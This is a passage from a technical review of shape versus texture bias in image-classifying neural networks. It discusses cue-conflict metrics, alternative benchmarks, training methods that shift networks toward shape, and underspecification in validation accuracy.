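Suppose a network classifies 100 cue-conflict images and gives 40 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 50 others. Its shape bias is 40/50, or 0.8. A network that gives 8 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 90 others also scores 0.8, although it recognises the shape a fifth as often.

Networks often give answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported shape and texture matches separately. Their standard ResNet-50 matched the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%, so about 40% of its answers matched neither.

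The shape bias score can also rise with hardly any gain in recognising shape. Hermann and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels with one trained to predict how far an image had been rotated, after retraining the final layer of both on ImageNet. Shape bias was 21.9% for the first and 32.3% for the second, mostly because texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8% of all images. Shape answers rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%. Anyone reporting a shape bias should therefore also report the percentages of shape and texture answers.

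### Raising the score without retraining

A network's shape-bias score can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images. Their main example was a large vision transformer from OpenCLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with captions. Its shape bias was 0.60 on the original images and 0.96, equal to the human score, after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. Shrinking the images to 64×64 pixels and enlarging them again gave 0.91.

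The effect also appeared in a standard ResNet-101, which reached 0.8 with a blur of 3 pixels. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separately reports a score of about 0.29 for a ResNet-101 without blur.

Blurring removes fine detail, which carries much of the texture, and leaves the broad outline. Wolff and colleagues do not report how many shape and texture answers each ratio is based on, so part of the rise may come from a drop in texture answers. The transformer was not reduced to guessing, though, since its accuracy across a benchmark of 17 sets of altered images fell only from 78% to 72%, which matches the human average.

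An earlier result for Imagen, a text-to-image model, prompted the experiment. Other researchers had used Imagen as a classifier, measured a shape bias of 0.99, and suggested that learning to generate images might explain it. But Imagen first shrinks its input to 64×64 pixels, and Wolff and colleagues found that this step alone could account for the high score.

They also argue that blurring makes the comparison with people fairer. The eye's optics and early visual processing weaken fine detail, especially when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. A blur of about 2.5 pixels approximates this loss at the image size participants saw. If that is right, part of the gap between people and networks comes from how much detail reaches the classifier, rather than how it uses that detail.

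### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The transferred textures also contain colour and small pieces of shape, such as parts of clock faces. They cover the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture signal in a network that pools evidence from the whole image. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

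Their alternative is to weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy survives. They used 800 images, 50 from each of 16 categories, and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the squares.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid, which leaves squares about 37 pixels wide.
- To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine variation but largely preserves strong edges.
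- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people classified the images with nearly the same timing as in the earlier study, but they chose from written category names and could answer "not clear". Each person saw only one version of any image. The table shows accuracy on altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| Classifier | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
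|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer trained on images and captions (CLIP) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape reduced accuracy the most for both people and networks, and far more for the basic ResNet-50 than for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The ranking of features depends on the kind of image. Networks trained on satellite photographs lost much more accuracy when texture was suppressed, and many of those trained on medical images depended strongly on colour.

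The comparison between shape and texture is less even than the table suggests, because the two alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' own measures, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture signal, while shuffling a 6×6 grid left about 18% of the shape signal. These measures are not on a common scale, but a stronger texture filter might well have reduced the networks' performance more.

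Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied only these grid lines onto unshuffled images. With an 8×8 grid, the lines alone cut the basic ResNet-50's accuracy to 54%, and full shuffling cut it to 7%. Shuffling does more than add lines, as they point out, but the lines could account for about half of this network's drop in accuracy. The lines had much less effect on ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, whose accuracy fell only to 91% with the lines and to 35% after shuffling.

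The results also depend on the choice of images. Most of the 800 photographs were ones a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and the 16 categories are easy to tell apart. When Burgert and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it kept on average 62% of its accuracy with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape disrupted. The network still relied more on local shape than on texture in 88% of classes, but it relied on texture more than it had with 16 categories, perhaps because telling dog breeds apart depends more on fur than telling a dog from a truck does.

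### Preference and reliance

The two studies mostly measure different things. The cue-conflict test measures preference, or which cue wins when shape and texture disagree, while suppression measures reliance, or how much accuracy depends on a cue when nothing contradicts it. A network can strongly prefer texture without relying on it much. For example, a network that can recognise a cat from either its outline or its fur will lose little accuracy when the fur is smoothed away, but it may still classify the cat as an elephant when the cat has elephant skin.

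The two tests also separate shape from texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues contrast local texture with the shape of the whole object, and their textures can contain small shapes, such as the individual clocks in a texture made of clocks. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of such small parts as local shape. A network that recognises objects from small contours would therefore look texture-biased in the first test and shape-reliant in the second.

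The results are compatible on global shape. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3×3 shuffle and people kept 97%, so neither needed the object's overall arrangement for most of these images. The suppression results are evidence against a stronger reading of the cue-conflict test, that convolutional networks recognise ordinary objects mainly by surface texture. But they don't rule out a texture preference, so the later paper's title is stronger than its evidence supports.

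### A benchmark with one cue per image

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues argued that the cue-conflict test cannot measure preference reliably either, because its two cues are not equally visible. When they asked people to name both cues in the images, people identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture 42%. This may partly explain why people chose shape so consistently in the original experiment, even when told to report texture.

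They also criticise the ratio, for the reason in the worked example above, and the restriction of answers to 16 categories. Suppose a network ranks rabbit, cat and dog, in that order, as the most likely classes for an image. Rabbit is not among the 16 categories, so the test records "cat", and the network may get credit for a shape it did not rank first. Across the convolutional networks they tested, this restriction raised shape answers from 4% to 20% of images and texture answers from 21% to 30%.

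The replacement dataset, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes have distinctive shapes, such as the hourglass, and ten have distinctive textures, such as the strawberry. Each test image contains only one cue. A shape image shows the object's contours as white lines on black, and a texture image consists of rearranged patches from the object's interior. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

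To measure a network's sensitivity to shape or texture, the researchers find the rank $r$ of that cue's correct label among all the network's classes for each image, and average $1/r$ over the images. A correct label contributes 1 if it ranks first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. This ratio alone doesn't show whether a network recognises neither cue, so the researchers also report the sensitivities separately, and such a network scores low on both.

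Several conclusions change under this benchmark:

| Question | Cue-conflict test | REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|
| Does a standard ResNet-50 prefer texture? | Yes, with a texture preference of 0.77 | No, with a texture preference of about 0.5 |
| Does adversarial training raise shape preference? | Yes | No significant change |
| Do more accurate ImageNet networks prefer shape? | Yes when the architecture varies, the opposite when the training varies | Yes in both cases |
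| What happens when a network's numbers are stored with fewer bits? | Shape preference rises as accuracy falls | Sensitivity to both cues falls, and so does shape preference |

The second row matters most for robust networks. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 5 had a shape sensitivity of 0.43 and a texture sensitivity of 0.51, compared with 0.56 and 0.57 for a standard ResNet-50. By this measure, the robust network was worse at recognising both shape and texture in isolation, so its high shape score on cue-conflict images may come more from lost texture recognition than from better shape recognition.

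The new benchmark may not settle the matter. Kim and colleagues validated it partly by checking that its results matched their expectations, including that adversarial training would favour neither shape nor texture because its perturbations are nearly invisible. But small perturbations can still change which features a network learns, so that expectation was doubtful. When they repeated the test on classes without a distinctive shape or texture, the results changed. None of the four training methods expected to favour shape produced a significant shift, but adversarial training did.

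The shape and texture scores also come from different classes, so a preference of 0.5 means that the network ranks hourglass outlines about as well as strawberry patches. The preference does not measure which cue the network would follow if the two conflicted, or which one it uses in a photograph that contains both.

### What a layer encodes and what the output uses

A texture-biased network can still encode shape. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units. The first is +1 for a cat's shape and −1 for an elephant's, and the second is +1 for cat fur and −1 for elephant skin. The final layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 1, adds the results, and outputs "cat" if the sum is positive. A cat with elephant skin gets 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so the network outputs "elephant". Yet a new classifier trained on the same two units to classify shape would always be right.

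Shape can be decoded from this layer but has little influence on the output. If blurring the image weakened the texture unit from −1 to −0.05, the sum would be +0.05 and the same weights would give the answer "cat". This is one way Wolff and colleagues' blur could raise shape bias without retraining.

Hermann and colleagues tested whether shape can be decoded from a network's activations. They froze a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, then trained linear classifiers on the activations to identify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images. Chance accuracy was 6.25%.

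| Network | Network's own answers matching shape | Shape decoded from the last convolutional layer | Texture decoded from the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.3% | 66.2% | 80.9% |
| AlexNet | 19.3% | 77.9% | 65.6% |

The layer thus contained far more information about shape than the network's answers reflected. Part of this gap arose because only the linear classifiers, not the original output layers, were trained on cue-conflict images. Shape also became harder to decode after the ResNet averaged each channel over its spatial positions, and in AlexNet's later layers. Hermann and colleagues infer that the classification layers remove some shape information before the network computes its class scores.

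In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated how much of a layer encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They gave every photograph several artificial textures, then checked which units responded similarly to the same object in different textures and which responded similarly to different objects in the same texture. In the last stage of a ResNet-50, they estimated that 349 of the 2,048 dimensions encode shape and 692 encode texture.

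The number of shape dimensions is hard to interpret on its own. The method uses a softmax to divide the layer's dimensions among the factors, so every factor gets a positive share even if no unit encodes it. A BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9×9 pixels, was assigned 276 shape dimensions although it cannot detect the outline of a whole object. Differences between networks are therefore more informative than the totals.

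In a second experiment, Islam and colleagues trained a small read-out network on a frozen ResNet-50 to mark which pixels belong to an object. Its masks scored 79.8 out of 100 for overlap with the true masks, compared with 82.2 when the whole network was trained for the task and 58.0 when the ResNet had random weights. They take this as evidence that ImageNet training already teaches a network almost everything it needs to outline objects.

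"Shape" here means only the silhouette, which a network can find from texture, for instance by marking every position where it detects fur. On images with artificial textures, the overlap score fell to 45.7, and a read-out that also had to name each pixel's class scored only 8.5, which fits this explanation. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored higher on both measures, at 60.3 and 26.4, but it too found many objects without labelling their pixels correctly.

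Decoding experiments like these show that information is present in a layer. Testing whether the classifier uses it would require changing that information inside the network and checking whether the class scores change. Islam and colleagues came close to this when they kept only the units most specific to shape or to texture. In the ImageNet-trained network, the texture units gave better masks, but the test measured how well the new read-out performed, not how the network itself classified images.

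## Training methods that shift networks from texture to shape

A network can encode shape without using it, so a training method can raise shape bias by changing either which features the layers encode or how much the output depends on features already encoded. Most methods alter the training images so that texture predicts the label less reliably.

### Repainting the photographs

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet with AdaIN, a fast style-transfer algorithm. AdaIN passes a photograph through a pretrained network, adjusts each feature channel so its mean and spread match those of a painting, and converts the result back into an image. The paintings came from a collection of 79,434. A stylized lemur keeps its outline, but brushstrokes unrelated to the animal replace its fur. The cue-conflict test images were made with a different, slower algorithm, so a network could not do well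 on the test just by adapting to AdaIN's artifacts.

To check that small patches no longer revealed the label in Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues trained a BagNet, which uses only 9×9-pixel patches, on both that dataset and ImageNet. Its top-5 accuracy was 70.0% on ImageNet and 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 92.9% and 79.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Training on the stylized images raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The table shows the network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and how well an object detector built on it locates objects in another dataset.

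| Training images | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet alone | 76.7% | 75.1 |

The 81% figure is for the network in the second row, which lost 16 points of accuracy. The network in the last row was more accurate than the standard one, but its final 60 passes through the data were on ordinary photographs, where texture predicts the label again. It also trained for longer than the standard network, which may explain some of its 0.6-point advantage. Geirhos and colleagues took the second row as a sign that features learned from stylized images generalise well to photographs. But all the networks trained on stylized images started from ImageNet weights, so part of the second network's 60.2% accuracy may come from that earlier training.

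### Cropping, colour and blur

Stylized images look nothing like what people see, so Hermann and colleagues tested whether more natural changes, starting with cropping, would also increase shape bias. Standard ImageNet training shows the network a random crop covering 8% to 100% of each photograph's area. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur and no outline. Using central crops instead raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its accuracy by about six points. Central crops also increased shape bias in three other architectures.

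They then returned to random crops and added changes one after another, applying the first three to a random half of the images.

| Change added | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
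| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions on three quarters of images | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Shape answers more than tripled, so the higher shape-bias score does not come only from fewer texture answers. Colour distortion and blur did not reduce accuracy. Rotating images by quarter turns left shape bias at 19.4%, so not every distortion helps.

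Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches had risen from 22.4% to 30.9% by the time larger crops were introduced. The last two changes raised shape bias by another 13 points but did not improve sketch accuracy, so beyond that point a higher shape-bias score did not mean better recognition of objects without texture.

### Changing the architecture

Architecture seems to affect shape bias less than the training images do. Hermann and colleagues measured a shape bias of 23.2% in a ResNet-50 and 20.2% in a version that used local attention instead of convolution.

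Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, tried a change that needs almost no training. A max-pooling layer passes on the largest activation in each small window. Raising its dilation from 1 to 2 makes a 3×3 window skip every other position, so its nine positions span a 5×5 area. This is meant to let later layers gather evidence from a wider region. They made this change in a pretrained ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, froze all its filters and trained only a new final layer on each of six small datasets.

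Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on traffic signs (about 16 of 953 images) and from 92.9% to 93.4% on black silhouettes (about 7 of 1,400). It fell slightly on sketches and cartoon faces. It also fell from 46.6% to 42.9% on textures and from 71.5% to 58.7% on dog breeds. Sawada and colleagues interpret this pattern as a shift towards shape, but they report no cue-conflict score. The losses may instead come from the frozen filters after the pooling layer, which receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. That would make dog breeds harder to tell apart whether or not the network relied more on shape.

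A second network in the same study provides more persuasive evidence. It was trained on ImageNet with wider spacing in its convolutional filters from the start, and it gained 3.1 points on sketches and 4.3 on cartoon faces but lost 26.5 on dog breeds.

### A schedule modelled on infant vision

Babies see blurred, low-contrast, nearly colourless images at first. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and degraded the training images to match. The simulated age rises as training proceeds, and it controls three alterations:

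- Blur follows visual acuity. For an image 224 pixels wide, an acuity of 20/600 becomes a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels, and 20/20 becomes 0.3.
- For contrast, a Fourier transform splits the image into waves of brightness, from coarse to fine, and the procedure deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold. The threshold falls with age.
- For colour, the procedure mixes the image with its greyscale version, using less grey as the age rises.

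Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories. The standard network had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. A fast schedule, with four months of development per pass through the data, gave a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0%. At two months per pass, shape bias was 0.83 and accuracy was about four points lower than the standard network's. At one month per pass, shape bias reached 0.90, which is in the range of human scores. These shape-bias scores are medians over the 16 test categories, so they are not strictly comparable with the pooled scores above.

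Lu and colleagues chose the three schedules from a sweep of 48 settings on a smaller dataset, based on accuracy and shape bias. They therefore chose partly by the same kind of score that the paper reports as its main result. This may have inflated the results a little, but it is unlikely to explain a jump from 0.34 to 0.83.

Contrast mattered most. A network trained with only the contrast schedule had a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone and 0.85 for all three together. The network gave fewer shape answers when Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, so that it saw the same degradations in random order.

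Lu and colleagues also used a test that does not depend on style transfer. Its images show scenes, such as a market or a bank of clouds, arranged so that the whole scene forms the outline of a cat or a teapot. The standard ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of images, a network trained on stylized images in 14.3%, and the network with the slowest schedule in 36.2%. The network trained on stylized images is among the most shape-biased on the cue-conflict test, yet it missed most of these outlines. Lu and colleagues conclude that a high cue-conflict score does not establish that a network processes shape.

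### Adversarial training as a shape intervention

Adversarial training changes how networks respond when texture or shape is missing, even though its objective has no texture term. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18s on ordinary images and tested them on altered ones. They disrupted texture by restyling images with paintings, or by pushing every colour value towards 0 or 255, which flattens shading and sharpens edges. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into squares and shuffling them.

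Zhang and Zhu added an undertrained standard network about as accurate as the robust one, because lower clean accuracy could itself explain a difference. The table rows below the first include only images that each network classified correctly before they were altered. The robust network's L-infinity budget was 8/255.

| Caltech-256 test images | Standard | Undertrained standard | Adversarially trained |
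|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 83.3% | 69.0% | 66.4% |
| Restyled | 16.8% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Colour values pushed to the extremes | 20.0% | 23.1% | 51.9% |
| Shuffled, 2×2 squares | 84.8% | 75.6% | 58.1% |
| Shuffled, 4×4 squares | 51.5% | 33.4% | 20.1% |

The robust network depended more on the arrangement of the image than the standard network did, and undertraining explains only part of the difference. The evidence on texture is more mixed. On restyled images, the robust network was three percentage points more accurate than the standard one but still misclassified four out of five. Its large advantage came on images whose colour values had been pushed towards the extremes, which does not simply remove texture. Neighbouring values of 0.45 and 0.55 end up close to 0 and 1, so faint texture in the mid-tones becomes stronger.

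Lu and colleagues compared adversarial training with their developmental schedule. The adversarially trained network had a lower shape bias than all three scheduled networks, and well below that of people. In a two-dimensional map of penultimate-layer activations, the adversarially trained and standard networks grouped the hidden-outline images mainly by scene, whereas the scheduled networks grouped them by shape. Lu and colleagues trained at three perturbation budgets, from 0.001 (a quarter of one colour step) to 4/255, but do not specify which one they used for the shape-bias result. This matters because a network trained at the smallest budget would be expected to differ little from a standard one.

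These findings are compatible because adversarial training can make a network more sensitive to layout than standard training does, without teaching it to recognise an outline spread across a scene. Results from Kim and colleagues' one-cue benchmark also suggest this, since their robust ResNet-50 was worse than a standard one at recognising either cue alone.

### Do these methods share a move to low spatial frequencies?

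Blur, noise, the infant schedule and adversarial training all make fine detail less useful to the network. One explanation is that they make it rely more on low spatial frequencies, the coarse patterns that make up an image's overall layout.

Adversarial training seems to shift networks from texture to shape. When Zhang and Zhu filtered Caltech-256 images to leave only low frequencies, an adversarially trained network kept 71.1% of its correct answers, compared with 15.8% for a standard network. With only high frequencies, the adversarially trained network kept 3.6% and the standard network kept 16.5%.

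Stylized-ImageNet is an exception, because training on it can increase a network's shape bias while making it more dependent on high frequencies. Geirhos and colleagues found that the network trained on it handled almost every distortion better than a standard network did, but handled blur worse. They suspect that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network came to depend on sharp edges. The infant schedule is a mixed case. Its contrast changes had far more effect than its blur, but they rely on a power threshold, which also removes much of the fine detail in photographs because that detail usually has little power.

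The account also implies that relying on low frequencies makes networks robust to adversarial attacks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks*. They used networks trained to match recordings from the human visual system, some of which resist attacks better than standard networks. They inferred which frequencies each network relied on from the frequencies at which its adversarial perturbations had the most power. Robustness correlated with reliance on the lowest frequencies (rank correlation 0.87) and more strongly with reliance on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image (0.98).

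To find out whether the frequencies caused the robustness, Shao and colleagues steered new networks towards each band. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions in which only the chosen band was intact. Outside it, they scrambled the phases of the waves, which keeps the amount of each frequency but destroys the structure it carries. The networks did shift towards the intended bands, but the robustness did not follow:

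- Steering towards the middle band lowered robustness, and stronger steering lowered it further.
- Steering towards low frequencies gave small gains or none, although the shift in reliance was much larger than in the brain-matched networks.
- Steering towards both bands at once left the networks less robust than the baseline.

Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency reliance is mostly a by-product of whatever makes the brain-matched networks robust. They did not use adversarial training to steer networks, so the robustness it produces could still depend partly on low frequencies. But a robust network's preference for coarse structure is no longer good evidence that this preference causes its robustness.

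### Does shape bias cause robustness to corruption?

Geirhos and colleagues had made a similar causal claim about shape. Training on a mix of stylized and ordinary images improved accuracy on 13 of 15 common corruptions, such as noise, fog and pixelation, and they attributed the improvement to the shape-based representation. But stylization both makes texture uninformative and exposes the network to a huge variety of appearances, and the result doesn't separate these effects.

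In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested whether shape bias itself makes networks more robust. They made several versions of the training images from 20 ImageNet classes. These included edge maps, which are white-on-black line drawings with no texture; stylized edges, which are edge maps repainted in the style of a painting; and an equal blend of stylized edges and the original photograph, which restores the natural texture. A ResNet-18 trained on one version for 75 passes, then on that version and ordinary photographs together for another 75. One network started on edge maps and then moved on to stylized photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary validation images.

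The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images, and the mean accuracy over 15 types of corruption at five strengths each. Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the sum of the two counts.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7% |
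| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edges | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6% |
| Stylized edges blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the standard network but did slightly worse on corrupted images. The network trained on blended images was the most robust, though it gave fewer shape answers than those trained on any other altered images. Mummadi and colleagues judge shape bias mainly by the number of shape answers. The network trained on stylized photographs had the strongest shape bias by the usual measure, which is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers. On either measure, the network with the strongest shape bias was not the most robust.

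Unequal weighting in the loss complicates the comparison. In the second stage, edge maps and stylized edges counted for only a hundredth as much as photographs, because giving them full weight reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Stylized photographs kept their full weight, which might have helped them. But weighting can't fully explain the difference in robustness, since the network that moved from edge maps to stylized photographs gave the most shape answers and was still six points less robust than the one trained on stylized photographs throughout.

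Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization works as strong data augmentation, varying the appearance of images while keeping them close to natural ones, and that the shape bias is a by-product. Two further results support this conclusion. Restyling photographs with other photographs worked nearly as well as using paintings, and the overall pattern held with 200 classes and with larger networks.

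### A cue added or a cue replaced

A higher shape bias suggests that a network has come to rely on shape instead of texture. To test this, Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020), in *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*, trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of seven classes, restyling 10% of the training images. They then decoded shape and texture from the network's penultimate layer, as Hermann and colleagues had done.

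| Training | Shape bias | Shape decoded | Texture decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 5.2% | 47.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary augmentation (flips, crops, colour changes) | 8.6% | 52.7% | 99.4% |
| Ordinary augmentation and stylization | 29.1% | 59.1% | 99.1% |

The layer gained shape information and lost almost no texture information, while the network's classifications became clearly more shape-based. Somavarapu and colleagues suggest that the final layer learns to ignore texture that earlier layers still encode.

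The texture result is weaker than it appears because the test was too easy to detect a moderate loss of texture information. Texture could be decoded with 63.8% accuracy even from an untrained network with random weights, and with accuracy at or near 100% from the trained networks. Texture also remained a good cue in the 90% of training images that kept it. Ordinary augmentation accounted for nearly half of the gain in decoded shape.

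Mummadi and colleagues froze the convolutional filters of a network trained only on photographs, then used stylized images to adjust only the scale and shift that each normalization layer applies to its channels. Shape answers rose from 63 to 130 on a set of 400 cue-conflict images, and texture answers fell from 39 to 13 on the 100 images where the researchers could count them. Adjusting the same few parameters on blurred images raised accuracy under blur from 43.0% to 77.3%. The filters had learned usable shape features from ordinary photographs, but the original scaling gave those features little influence on the network's answers.

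## What validation accuracy misses

The networks in Mummadi and colleagues' study were about equally accurate on ordinary photographs but differed widely in how often they classified images by shape. Validation accuracy missed this difference because it measures only the share of correct answers on images much like the training images, where outline, texture, colour and background usually indicate the same class. A network can therefore rely on any of these features and get mostly the same images right.

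### Two cues and one score

Suppose two networks have to tell cats from dogs, and every image contains two cues, an outline and a fur texture. Each cue points to the correct animal 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. One network uses only the outline and the other uses only the fur.

| Outline | Fur | Share of images | Outline network | Fur network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 81% | Right | Right |
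| Correct | Misleading | 9% | Right | Wrong |
| Misleading | Correct | 9% | Wrong | Right |
| Misleading | Misleading | 1% | Wrong | Wrong |

Suppose one network tells cats from dogs by their fur and another by their outline. Both score 90% on the validation set, but they give different answers on 18% of the images. If a researcher replaces the fur in every image with randomly chosen cat or dog fur, the fur network's accuracy drops to 50% and the outline network's stays at 90%.

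A network that uses both cues also scores 90%. When the cues disagree, each is right half the time, so the network classifies half of those images correctly whichever cue it follows. A larger validation set would measure the accuracy more precisely but would not show which cues the network uses.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They contrast this with a structural conflict, where the most accurate classifier must use an undesirable signal. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Every accurate network trained on such images should share this flaw. In an underspecified problem, however, an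 arbitrary choice such as the random starting weights can determine which cue a network learns.

By these definitions, the task of Tsipras and colleagues is a structural conflict, while in Li and Li's model accuracy does not determine whether the classifier learns robust or fragile features.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

*Paradox in Deep Neural Networks* (Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner, 2019) compared 20 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, ten trained from scratch and ten made by briefly retraining one of the first ten on altered images. All 20 scored between 69% and 73% on ordinary validation images, but their average accuracy under eight manipulations, including lower contrast, coloured lighting, blur and several kinds of noise, ranged from 53% to 65%. This spread is unsurprising, since retraining on a manipulation helps with that manipulation, but the networks would have seemed nearly equal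 to someone who saw only their ordinary scores.

Comparing the weights would not have helped much either. One pair of the smaller CIFAR-10 networks had weights that were 99% correlated, but their patterns of accuracy across the manipulations had zero correlation.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They then tested the models on images corrupted at the highest strength and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

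| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Lower contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which networks would do better on pixelated ones. Accuracy varied little on images with altered brightness and on ObjectNet, so the random seed affects some properties much more than others.

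On average, two of these networks gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary validation images. If two networks with 75.9% accuracy made their mistakes independently, one would be right and the other wrong on about 37% of images, so networks from the same procedure have much, but not everything, in common. Disagreement rose to 51% on ObjectNet, partly because most answers there were wrong and two wrong answers can differ.

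Architecture can also change which errors a network makes without changing its overall accuracy. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained 100 deep, narrow ResNets and 100 shallower, wider ones on CIFAR-10. The two groups' average accuracies were statistically indistinguishable, but they failed on different images more often than chance would explain. On ImageNet, wide and deep networks of similar overall accuracy differed significantly in accuracy on 419 of the 1,000 classes, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

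The class differences were small, though. The wide networks correctly classified 74.9% of images in the building and landform classes and the deep ones 74.6%, and both scored 81.6% on dogs. With 100 networks in each group, even a 0.3-point difference is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that the two designs rely on different visual cues. Nguyen and colleagues did not test which cues the networks used.

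### Are the features interchangeable?

McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020) give evidence for the opposite view in *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*. They took ten convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, with accuracies from 71% to 83%. For each pair, they fitted a linear map to approximate network B's final representation from network A's, using the 1.3 million training images without their labels. They then fed the converted activations into B's final layer. The median change in accuracy, relative to A's own, was −1.9%, and the worst was −11.6%. They conclude that the features one network learns are also learned by every other.

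The two-cue example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose each cue is coded as +1 for cat and −1 for dog. The cues agree on 82% of images and disagree on 18%, so their correlation is 0.64. The best linear map from the outline unit to the fur unit multiplies the outline unit's value by 0.64, which leaves its sign unchanged. The fur network's final layer therefore still labels the converted images with 90% accuracy, although the two networks use entirely different cues. A linear map fitted on ordinary images can translate between any cues that tend to occur together.

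McNeely-White and colleagues also warn that a researcher who has the weights of both final layers can often calculate a map that makes model B's final layer reproduce model A's class scores, so accuracy can stay high even when the features have little in common. They fitted their own maps without those weights, so their maps are better evidence than a calculated one would be. But the test would be more informative on images in which the cues conflict, or on inverted images like those Jones and colleagues used to separate features that usually occur together.

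### One architecture, 48 ways to train it

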